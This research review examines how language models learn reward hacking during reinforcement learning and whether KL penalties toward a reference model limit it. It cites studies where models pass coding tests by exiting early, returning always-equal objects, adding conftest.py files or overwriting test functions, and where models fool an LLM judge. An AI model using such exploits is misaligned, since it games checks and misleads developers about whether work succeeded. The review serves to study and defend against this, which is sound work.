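A model can know how to exploit tasks but rarely do so unless asked, as EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't ask, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the tasks, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

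EleutherAI also found that smaller Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly in reinforcement learning, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. The group suspects this is because the models were only weakly inclined to hack. A weaker inclination would raise the KL penalty for hacking only slightly. If one reference model is five times less likely than another to use an exploit, the KL divergence of a policy that always uses it is only ln 5, or 1.6, nats higher. At β = 0.02, that adds 0.03 to the penalty, against a reward of 1 for passing. A weak inclination probably helps mainly because the exploit then rarely comes up in training.

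### Training on documents about hacks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught models about exploits either by describing them in the prompt or by synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated articles and posts. The finetuning imitates what could happen if material about hacks slipped into a model's pretraining data. The models then went through reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding environments, where three exploits worked. Models could use the early exit. They could also return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds, or add a file called `conftest.py`, which can make the testing software report failed tests as passed.

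Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated this experiment with open models. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and blog posts, and then briefly on ordinary instruction data. The documents taught the models a lot about reward hacking but made them very little more inclined to do it. The document-trained models named the exploits in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. On coding problems with no hints, the document-trained models almost never cheated, and the original models never did.

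The team then trained each model twice with reinforcement learning, again without hints. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Because of a configuration mistake, the team also ran a version in which the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In that version, all four models learned to cheat.

The difference between Olmo and GPT-OSS is hard to interpret. The team used Olmo models from before any post-training, whereas OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models. That training may have made them less likely to cheat, or the two families may differ for other reasons. The team also didn't mix the documents with other text, whereas real pretraining data would include a vast amount of it.

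The researchers set β to 0 in all of these runs and varied it only in experiments where the prompt described the exploits. The document experiment therefore tests the effect of the starting model, not the KL penalty. Its results suggest that the penalty would have been small. If a document-trained model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts serves as the reference, a policy that always cheats has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from it. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.14.

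Other open models behaved like Olmo. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four models similar documents and then 500 steps of reinforcement learning, with prompts that did not mention hacking. All four learned to hack, but they favored different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly used the early exit, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used `conftest.py`.

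Documents can also make a model more or less inclined to cheat without teaching it any particular exploit. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other said it never did this, but neither contained a demonstration. On tasks that tempted the model to cut corners, the largest model's hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% when it was trained on the first set, and fell to 3.5% when it was trained on the second instead.

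The documents changed the rate of serious cheating by larger factors, but such cheating remained very rare. On Python problems, a smaller model tried to overwrite the test function in 0.02% of attempts. The documents about a cheating Claude raised this to 0.09%, and those about an honest Claude lowered it to 0.01%. The KL divergence needed to make the model certain to try this fell from 8.5 to 7.0 nats with the first set of documents and rose to 9.2 with the second.

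More realistic post-training then reduced test overwriting to zero, or to a rate the team could not distinguish from zero. But the models may have retained some of what they learned from the documents. In a further experiment, the team took models that showed very little reward-seeking after supervised training and trained them with reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more afterward, but those that had earlier trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often. A reference model can therefore show little reward-seeking in tests and still pick it up more readily in later training than another model with similar test results.

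### A few cheating examples

Supervised training usually comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its examples can demonstrate exploits directly. In the arithmetic-puzzle experiment described earlier, Khalifa and colleagues found that supervised training could make an honest model cheat almost every time, even when only 1.2% of the examples contained cheating. The cheating got into the examples unintentionally, because o4-mini, the OpenAI reasoning model that produced them, sometimes tampered with the test when it could not solve the puzzle.

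Following common practice, the team had also kept only the solutions that passed the tests, which left 15,599 examples. This filter removed o4-mini's honest failures but kept every successful cheat, about 190 of them. Checking the arithmetic would have caught the cheats, but most real coding tasks have no such independent check.

After the supervised training, the models still cheated in almost no attempts, so a developer who tested them at that point would have found little wrong. But several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training.

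The researchers trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, to see how much the share of cheating examples mattered. Models trained on the 5% sets were the slowest to start cheating in reinforcement learning. One of the three models eventually cheated about 80% of the time with every set. The other two levelled off at about 19% and 40% after training on the 5% set, and at 45–52% after training on the 10% or 20% set.

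The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on o4-mini's cheats replaced the test function in nearly all of its own cheats. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach, and never altered the tests.

These examples matter for the KL penalty because the reference is usually the model produced by supervised training. If that model reproduced the 1.2% share of cheating, making cheating certain would require only 4.4 nats of KL divergence. A developer could use the earlier pretrained model as the reference instead, but the penalty would then also discourage everything else the supervised examples had taught.

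### The same exploit in another context

The penalty compares the two models in the same context. An exploit that the reference almost never uses at the start of a task may be quite likely after a failed test, or in a code base that already contains a similar trick, so the penalty for using it there would be small.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues measured how strongly earlier cheating affects a model's behavior. They showed models several solutions to other problems and asked for a solution to a new one. An agent they had trained to hack with `conftest.py` had written the solutions shown, all of which had passed a careless test suite. They had not trained the tested models to hack, so the results indicate how each would behave as a reference. The last column gives the divergence needed to make cheating certain if every task had the average cheating rate. If the rate varies between tasks, the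 average divergence needed is higher.

| Model | Cheats after 3 earlier solutions | Cheats after 10 | Nats to make cheating certain after 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 5.5 |

The models almost never cheated when the earlier solutions came from an agent with only the document training or only the reinforcement learning. So the hacks in the examples, rather than the mere presence of a colleague's code, seem to explain the high cheating rates.

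Failing a test made some of the more resistant models cheat as well. When GPT-5.5's first solution failed, the researchers showed it the error messages and let it try again. It then cheated in 14.5% of these cases when it could see three earlier solutions, and in 24.9% when it could see ten. At 24.9%, making cheating certain would require a KL divergence of 1.4 nats instead of 5.5.

The comments around an exploit can matter too. The team passed the early exit along a chain of models, each seeing the previous one's code. In one chain, the models added increasingly persuasive comments to justify the exit. With ten examples in view, Llama-3.3-70B had never copied the original version after failing a test, but it copied the chain's final version in 38% of such cases.

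The KL penalty is computed separately for each run, so it can miss most of the effect of an exploit that spreads between runs. If an agent leaves a hack in a shared code base, that run's penalty includes the full divergence from the reference model, which would rarely write such a hack. In the next run the hack is already in the context, so the reference is more likely to imitate it and the penalty for copying it is lower. Some of the models that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested picked up exploits from a shared record of earlier attempts.

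A prompt that forbids cheating should have the opposite effect, since it makes the reference less likely to cheat. In the same study, prompts that described the exploits and forbade them delayed and reduced hacking during reinforcement learning but did not prevent it.

### Estimating the probability of a rare exploit

To work out how much divergence an exploit requires, a developer needs to know its probability under the reference model. The developer can estimate this by sampling runs and counting exploits if the exploit is fairly common, but one that occurs once in a billion runs will not turn up in any practical sample.

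EleutherAI tried to estimate such probabilities with importance sampling. The researchers began a model's reasoning for it with a few words that pointed toward an exploit, then let the model finish. If an opening leads to the exploit one time in ten, and the model would write that opening by itself one time in a million, this route contributes one in ten million to the exploit's probability. In practice the program draws many openings from a second model and weights each result by

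probability of the opening under the tested model / its probability under the second model

The researchers made the second model by training a copy of the tested model to write exploits without any reasoning. They expected its reasoning to lead toward exploits while still resembling the tested model's.

The group tested GPT-OSS-20B. They gradually trained it on exploits so that it produced them often enough to count, and compared the counts with the estimates. The last two columns convert each probability into the divergence that would make the exploit certain.

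| Training step | Estimated probability | Counted probability | Nats, from the estimate | Nats, from the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 19.6 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 | 9.9 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

The early estimates were too low by factors of hundreds to about 100,000. Such underestimates are dangerous because they make the penalty look more protective than it is. The first count is rough, since it is based on two exploits in around 10,000 attempts. Later in training the estimates came closer to the counts, but some exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

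The method failed early on because most of the first exploits were apparently accidents, which openings about cheating missed. At step 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits came after reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned about the task in an ordinary way and then written code that happened to exploit the checker. By step 44, that share had fallen to 17%. Reinforcement learning rewards accidental exploits as much as deliberate ones, so the probability that matters for the penalty includes both.

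The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Measured over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. This was an easy test, since eight of the ten came from a model that had never trained on exploits. The log-probability of sample exploits, which is simpler to compute, did no better than chance. An exploit can take many forms, so the probability of one particular text may be a poor guide to the total probability of an exploit. EleutherAI used only supervised training and has not shown that the trend predicts exploits in reinforcement learning.

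### Would a better reference help?

The best policy under the penalty keeps the reference's ratio of cheating to honest solutions on each task, so a reference with a lower ratio should lead to a policy that cheats less. Developers could try to lower the ratio by using a stronger model as the reference, filtering the reference's training data, or training it to have a more honest character.

A stronger model solves more tasks honestly. On the hard task in the earlier example, the reference cheated in 1% of attempts and succeeded honestly in 0.1%, so 91% of its passes were exploits. If a stronger model cheats just as often but succeeds honestly in 10% of attempts, the exploit share falls to 9%. Baronio and colleagues moved from a 7-billion-parameter model to QwQ-32B for this reason, but it also cheated at times, optimizing the easy operations and leaving the one that mattered to the standard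 implementation, until the team stopped rewarding such programs. They used no KL penalty in this setup, so any benefit came from the new starting point.

A stronger model does not necessarily have a better ratio. Most of the weaker open models that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested almost never copied an exploit from earlier code, while several of the strongest models often did. The weaker models may have failed to recognize the exploit or to make it work. But GPT-5.5, which is strong, also rarely copied exploits on its first try, so capability alone does not determine how often a model copies them.

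Filtering strengthens the KL penalty only slightly, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of an exploit's rarity. Making an exploit 1,000 times rarer under the reference adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence needed to make it certain, which at β = 0.02 adds 0.14 to the penalty. The larger benefit, which doesn't depend on the penalty, is that the agent is less likely to come across the exploit during training. In 100,000 training attempts, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up about 100 times, and one with a probability of 1 in a million will probably not turn up at all. This protection lasts only while the probability stays low, and further training or new contexts can raise it. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment gives some support for a clean start, since six of the eight models that had not seen o4-mini's cheats stayed honest throughout reinforcement learning. But filtering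 out all knowledge of exploits would also remove knowledge that an honest programmer needs, such as what `conftest.py` does.

Character training tries to make a model less inclined to cheat without removing its knowledge of how to do so. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether the effects of this training survive when reinforcement learning rewards cheating. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow short constitutions that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They used synthetic documents, then example answers, then reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the constitution. They then trained the models for 50 steps on exploitable coding tasks, with up to 32 tool calls per attempt.

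Cheating was measured on other programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. During training, the original GPT-OSS-20B went from cheating on 3% of these tasks to 38%. A model whose constitution simply told it to follow the rules went from 0.5% to 52%. Another, whose constitution derived the rules from a broader value, ended at 13%, but results varied too much between repeated runs to attribute the difference to the constitution. Rewarding the models for following the constitution during the same training did not reduce cheating on these tasks either.

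Some of the character survived reinforcement learning. On simple writing tasks whose prompts revealed an easily gamed scoring rule, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Khursheed and colleagues also describe an experiment by Colognese and Ward in which models trained to have an anti-cheating character, if they learned to hack, more often left their hacks out of their reasoning.

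This is evidence against relying on character training alone, but not against using a character-trained model as the reference for a KL penalty. Khursheed and colleagues trained with GRPO and mention no KL penalty. If they used none, nothing in the objective pulled the models back toward their original character.

The closed-form optimum gives an idea of what a penalty could have added. The calculation assumes tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, a reward of 1 for passing, and the cheating rates from before the reinforcement learning, which were 3% for the original model and 0.5% for the first character-trained one.

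| β | Best policy's cheating rate, original model as reference | Best policy's cheating rate, character-trained model as reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99% |

The better reference makes a large difference under a strong penalty and almost none under a weak one. But a penalty that strong would also prevent much honest learning.

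## Why a model trained by imitation leaves room for exploits in new situations

Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that stays close to its reference model is not certain to be honest, even if every programmer whose work went into the model's training was honest and never cheated on a test. Their reason is that the KL penalty ties the agent to a model that imitates the programmers, not to the programmers themselves.

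### Close to the imitator, far from the people

In what follows, the trusted policy is the programmers' behavior, and the imitator is the model trained on it. Imitation training raises the probability that the imitator assigns to what the programmers did, which makes KL(trusted‖imitator) small. The penalty limits KL(agent‖imitator). But the developer wants KL(agent‖trusted) to be small, and keeping the other two divergences small does not limit it.

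KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within five kilometres of a third are within ten kilometres of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove this with biased coins. The trusted coin always lands tails, while the imitator's and the agent's coins both land heads 1% of the time. KL(trusted‖imitator) is −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero. But KL(agent‖trusted) is infinite, because the agent's coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. The same is true for any chance of heads above zero.

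If heads stands for cheating, the example also shows that imitation training does little to remove cheating once it is rare. The middle column below shows the most that further training could gain by eliminating it.

| Imitator's chance of cheating | KL(trusted‖imitator), in nats | Nats for the agent to make cheating certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
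| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

An imitator can therefore perform almost perfectly on its training objective, and a policy regularized toward it can still exploit the task within a modest KL budget.

### The Bayesian imitator

Because a better imitator might rule out cheating, Cohen and colleagues study an ideal one, which predicts the trusted people's actions by Bayesian reasoning. It starts with many hypotheses about how these people choose their actions. Each hypothesis has a weight and gives a probability to every possible next action. When the people act, the hypotheses that predicted the action well gain weight. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the probabilities from all the hypotheses.

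In a familiar situation, this imitator slowly becomes confident as it sees more data. If it starts by treating every cheating rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then sees a million honest attempts, it assigns a probability of about one in a million to the next attempt being a cheat.

Past data may not help at all in a new situation. Suppose one hypothesis is that programmers are always honest, and another is that they are honest until a build server first returns a certain error, and cheat from then on. If the error has never occurred, both hypotheses have made the same predictions, so past data can't favor either one and only their starting weights set them apart.

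Those weights depend on description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that specifies an event or a rule. In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs that make predictions, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>. The hypothesis with the exception for the server error is longer than the plain one, so it starts with less weight, but more than zero.

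### The novel-situation theorem

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues uses this residual weight to show a limit on what KL regularization can prevent. Suppose an event happens for the first time, and the agent's goal is a score for its whole history, such as the sum of its rewards. For any target below the best expected score that the Bayesian model predicts the agent could achieve from that point, some policy beats the target. That policy's total KL divergence from the imitator, from the event onward, is less than an amount that depends only on description lengths.

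The proof constructs this policy with a program that searches through possible policies until it finds one that beats the target, then follows it. The program must contain a description of the scoring rule and a number that determines when the search can stop. We call the resulting policy the maximizer.

Now take any of the imitator's hypotheses and modify it as follows: until the event happens, predict what the original hypothesis predicts, and afterward predict that people will act like the maximizer. The modified program is longer than the original by at most

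Δ = length of the event + length of the scoring rule + length of the stopping number + d

where d is a constant for the code that joins the parts together. The modified hypothesis therefore starts with at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original. Until the event, the two make identical predictions, so this ratio never changes.

Every hypothesis has such a modified version. When the event occurs, the modified versions together hold at least a fraction 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the total weight, and they all predict the maximizer's behavior. For any sequence of later actions,

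imitator's probability ≥ 2<sup>−Δ</sup> × maximizer's probability

The log-ratio of the maximizer to the imitator is therefore at most Δ × ln 2, so its average, the KL divergence, is too.

This bound includes neither the length of the agent's remaining life nor the amount of training data. As with the silent teacher described earlier, nearly all the divergence comes from the switch in behavior. The agent can also wait for a suitable event before switching, if the task allows the delay.

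### From bits to nats

If the description lengths and the constant add up to 100 bits, the maximizer's KL divergence from the imitator is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats. The theorem as stated in the preprint divides by log 2, but the correct step in its proof is to multiply by log 2. With natural logarithms, the stated version gives 144 nats, which is still a valid bound but about twice as large as the one that follows from the proof.

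Over a run of 20,000 tokens, 69 nats averages about 0.0035 nats per token. It is also less than a third of the 228 nats in the trained terminal agent's successful runs, so if β had been high enough for the KL penalty to outweigh the reward from the switch, the penalty would have outweighed the reward from those runs too.

### Why more data helps so little

More training data can help only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented. Once the people it imitates have met a situation, the imitator has evidence about how they behave in it, so a later unprecedented event has to be more complicated. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of an adult's life with the simplest one in the second month of a baby's life.

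They prove that this process is extremely slow. Over time, the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The proof only requires counting time steps. Reaching a given count is always a new event, and some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power of 100, have very short descriptions.

An agent will not reach step 10<sup>100</sup>, so this result overstates the problem for real systems. For a run of limited length, a rough calculation gives faster growth in the divergence that the switch requires. Suppose the history already contains a trillion tokens and the agent's run adds 20,000. Picking out a moment within the run means choosing one of about 50 million stretches of that length, which takes about 26 bits plus some overhead. Doubling the training data adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the required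 divergence.

### Total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence works worse, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself and not an imitation. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event.

Suppose the limit is 0.01. The agent can then move one percentage point of probability from ordinary behavior to whatever scores highest, even if the trusted people would never do it. Under the best policy within that limit, only the actions with the highest expected score become more likely. If a policy made any other action more likely, it could raise its score by shifting a little of that added probability to a better action. The distance would not grow, because lowering the first action's probability would reduce it by as much as raising the second's could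 add.

If the reference policy were a perfect copy of honest people, it would give cheating zero probability, and any finite limit on KL divergence would rule cheating out completely. But a Bayesian imitator assigns nonzero probability to almost every action, so a finite limit can still allow cheating.

### Does the argument apply to real agents?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and infer that networks may become more vulnerable as they come closer to this ideal. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several recent studies of a bias toward simple patterns in large neural networks, which is some evidence that the comparison is apt. But the proof requires a predictor to reserve probability for every short program consistent with its data, and a general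 preference for simplicity does not establish that networks do this.

The size of the constant d matters just as much. Cohen and colleagues call it small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but even a short program can be large relative to a KL budget. If the whole construction took 500 characters of code at eight bits each, it would come to 4,000 bits, or about 2,800 nats. The 228 nats in the terminal agent's runs would cover only 41 characters. Description lengths also depend on the programming language, and nobody knows which language, if any, would describe a neural network's preferences.

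These figures don't show that a real exploit would require a large KL divergence, since the theorem gives only an upper bound. "This programmer now just wants the tests to pass" might be a very short hypothesis for a language model, particularly one trained on so much text about people who behave that way. In the silent-teacher experiment, a budget of 20 nats, or 29 bits, was enough to redirect an imitator into simple behavior. But that experiment didn't test whether high-reward policies are simple because they earn high reward. The argument depends on this step, which Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified.

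Developers usually can't compare an agent with the people who produced its training data, because nobody knows the probabilities of those people's actions. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* avoids this problem by replacing the people with a language model, called the oracle. A teacher model learns to imitate the oracle, and a student learns to imitate the teacher, so researchers can measure whether the student drifts from the oracle as it gets closer to the teacher. The same design could test an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the teacher.

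Much also depends on how new the agent's situations are. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves performance guarantees for imitation in settings with a finite number of states or a simple linear structure, where the examples are independent runs by one fixed expert. The guarantees also assume that probabilities don't fall below a minimum and that the imitator can represent a smoothed version of the expert. Under these conditions, enough examples can cover the situations that matter. A coding agent's situations are only partly new, because almost every long transcript is new word for word but most failing tests resemble ones that programmers have dealt with before.

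Even where the theorem applies, it concerns high scores, not cheating. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the maximum reward permanently by taking control of the reward itself, and they assume that near-maximal scores are dangerous. In an ordinary coding task, an honest fix also earns the maximum, so the policy in the theorem might just fix the bug.

However, the proof can be adapted to this case because it works for any behavior with a short description. If the rule "overwrite the tests" replaces the maximizer, the imitator must still give that rule some probability after a new event. An honest solution to a hard problem may have a much longer description than the exploit, and if the people imitated could not have found that solution, nothing else raises the probability the imitator gives it. The argument is therefore most worrying for tasks that are unfamiliar and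 too hard for the people in the training data.

Some readers of the paper doubt that imitation is the weak point. They argue that if an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate from past normal behavior too. One answer is that rewards are often easier to extrapolate than behavior. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This answer supports the claim that an agent can extrapolate rewards to a new situation without being able to extrapolate normal behavior. But it also counts against strict imitation as a remedy, since a limit that blocks strange exploits would also block strange and valuable solutions.

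### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the imitator. The new imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

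| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the code | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Report that the task is broken | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Edit the tests | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that assigned equal probability to the two hypotheses would edit the tests 10% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never edits them, because under one of the plausible hypotheses the person never would.

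A number α determines which hypotheses are in the set of plausible hypotheses. A hypothesis stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all likelier hypotheses, so a smaller α keeps more of them. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

As long as it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only raise the divergence, so

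KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖trusted)

A limit on the left-hand side now also limits the right-hand side, which closes the gap in the coin example. If the trusted person never cheats, any agent with a finite divergence from the pessimistic imitator never cheats either. The agent must be allowed to ask for help instead of acting, because otherwise every available policy might have an infinite divergence.

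Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. The agent chooses four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, with different probabilities for each client. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about those probabilities. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator requested help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any run.

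### What the guarantee costs

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the toy result suggests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite. Requests therefore become rare, though they may never stop. But the bound on this sum grows with the cube of 1/α, and α must be smaller than the weight of the true hypothesis. For the travel agent, if all hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>.

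*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a discussion of the work, includes a commenter's example in which the imitator has to ask very often. There are N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. At most decisions, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, but at one unknown decision all the false ones recommend the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell that decision from the others, so it has to ask every time, and an ordinary answer eliminates only one hypothesis. It therefore makes about N requests, which is 1 divided by the starting weight of the true hypothesis. The commenter thought that weight could be below 2 to the power of −10<sup>14</sup> for a realistic model of a person.

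One author agreed that the case was valid but called it unrealistic, expecting that in practice most false hypotheses would make mistakes early and often, so that each answer would eliminate a large share of them. Another participant sketched a method that needs fewer requests, for a simplified setting with two actions and a person who never acts at random. It assumes that dangerous hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε and the true one has a weight of at least δ. The imitator acts alone when one action leads by more than ε and otherwise asks. This takes roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ requests, so it helps only if ε/δ is manageable, and the first commenter thought ε/δ might be 2<sup>100</sup> or more.

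The guarantee also requires that the hypotheses include a correct model of the person being imitated, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic, and they offer no general method for choosing α. The people must also be trustworthy, because if the programmers in the training data sometimes cheat, a pessimistic imitation of them can cheat too. The method deliberately limits how far an agent can go beyond what people might do, and Cohen and colleagues hope for performance somewhat above human level without catastrophes, not the best possible performance.

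Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Ordinary training produces one network with one set of probabilities, but the pessimistic imitator needs every plausible alternative. Developers could train several networks and take the lowest probability among them, but networks trained on the same data may all miss the same possibilities. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2025) get cautious behavior from an ensemble of networks without tuning it for each task, but their networks represent uncertainty about the reward, not about what a person would do.

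### Later attempts

Other proposals apply the same pessimism to what might happen in the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) search for cautious but plausible hypotheses and use them to bound the probability that an action causes harm, so that a system could reject dangerous actions. They leave open how to turn this into a practical safeguard.

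*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) had already described an agent that pursues reward pessimistically and asks a mentor for help less and less often. Such an agent might outperform the mentor, which an imitator can't be expected to do, but the paper gives only informal arguments that it would.

Ebtekar and Cohen simplify this approach and drop the KL penalty. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number. After a long period of good rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from anything new. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor acts in its place. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving the worst reward forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

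The safety proof uses the same technique as the novel-situation theorem, but to the opposite effect. For any simple event that has never happened, the agent's model of the world includes hypotheses in which everything is normal until the event happens, and the reward is −L from then on. Past data can't rule out these hypotheses, so the agent avoids causing the event or hands control to the mentor. If L is at least 2 to the power of the event's description length plus a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does.

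Each additional bit in the description of a danger doubles the L that this guarantee requires, so a total of 30 bits requires an L of about a billion. The bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent is also uncomputable, and it avoids beneficial new events as readily as harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

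## Experiments that vary the strength of the penalty

The calculations so far mostly describe the policy that training would reach at its optimum. Real training stops short of that, so the direct way to learn the penalty's effect is to train the same model at several values of β and compare the results. Few teams have done this on tasks that can be exploited.

### A curve that rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of a model's replies changes as the model moves away from its reference. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained GPT-3 policies to score highly with the smaller models. They used the large model's score to check whether the replies were improving.

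True reward rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the curve

true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later.

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most runs, but they varied its strength, β, in one set. In that set, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had diverged from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which a developer could also achieve by ending training sooner. At any given divergence, the penalized policies scored higher with the imperfect reward model, but their true reward was not measurably higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be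 particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how fast the policy changes, which slows its drift from the starting model even at β = 0.

They also found that divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods. Picking the best of 60,000 sampled replies requires only about 10 nats of divergence, while reinforcement learning needed far more to produce the same improvement or the same damage. They note that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially within a small KL budget. An exploit that takes a few tokens is such a change, although the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately.

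### A judge that the model can fool

Ackermann and colleagues found the clearest benefit from the penalty. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using two versions of the reward. In one, a simple rule compared the model's answer with the correct one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model read the problem, the correct answer and the model's reply, then graded the reply's correctness from 1 to 5. Both versions also gave some reward for correct formatting.

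One study compared the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared length of the gradient so that training favors policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. The idea is that reward earned by fooling a grader is often more sensitive to small weight changes than reward earned by good answers.

The table gives accuracy on test problems, checked against the correct answers.

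| Grader and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

When the 1.5B model was trained with the model judge and no KL penalty, it ended up far worse than before training. Adding the penalty prevented this. When the 0.5B model was trained without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early. The team saw replies full of excess brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly scored highly.

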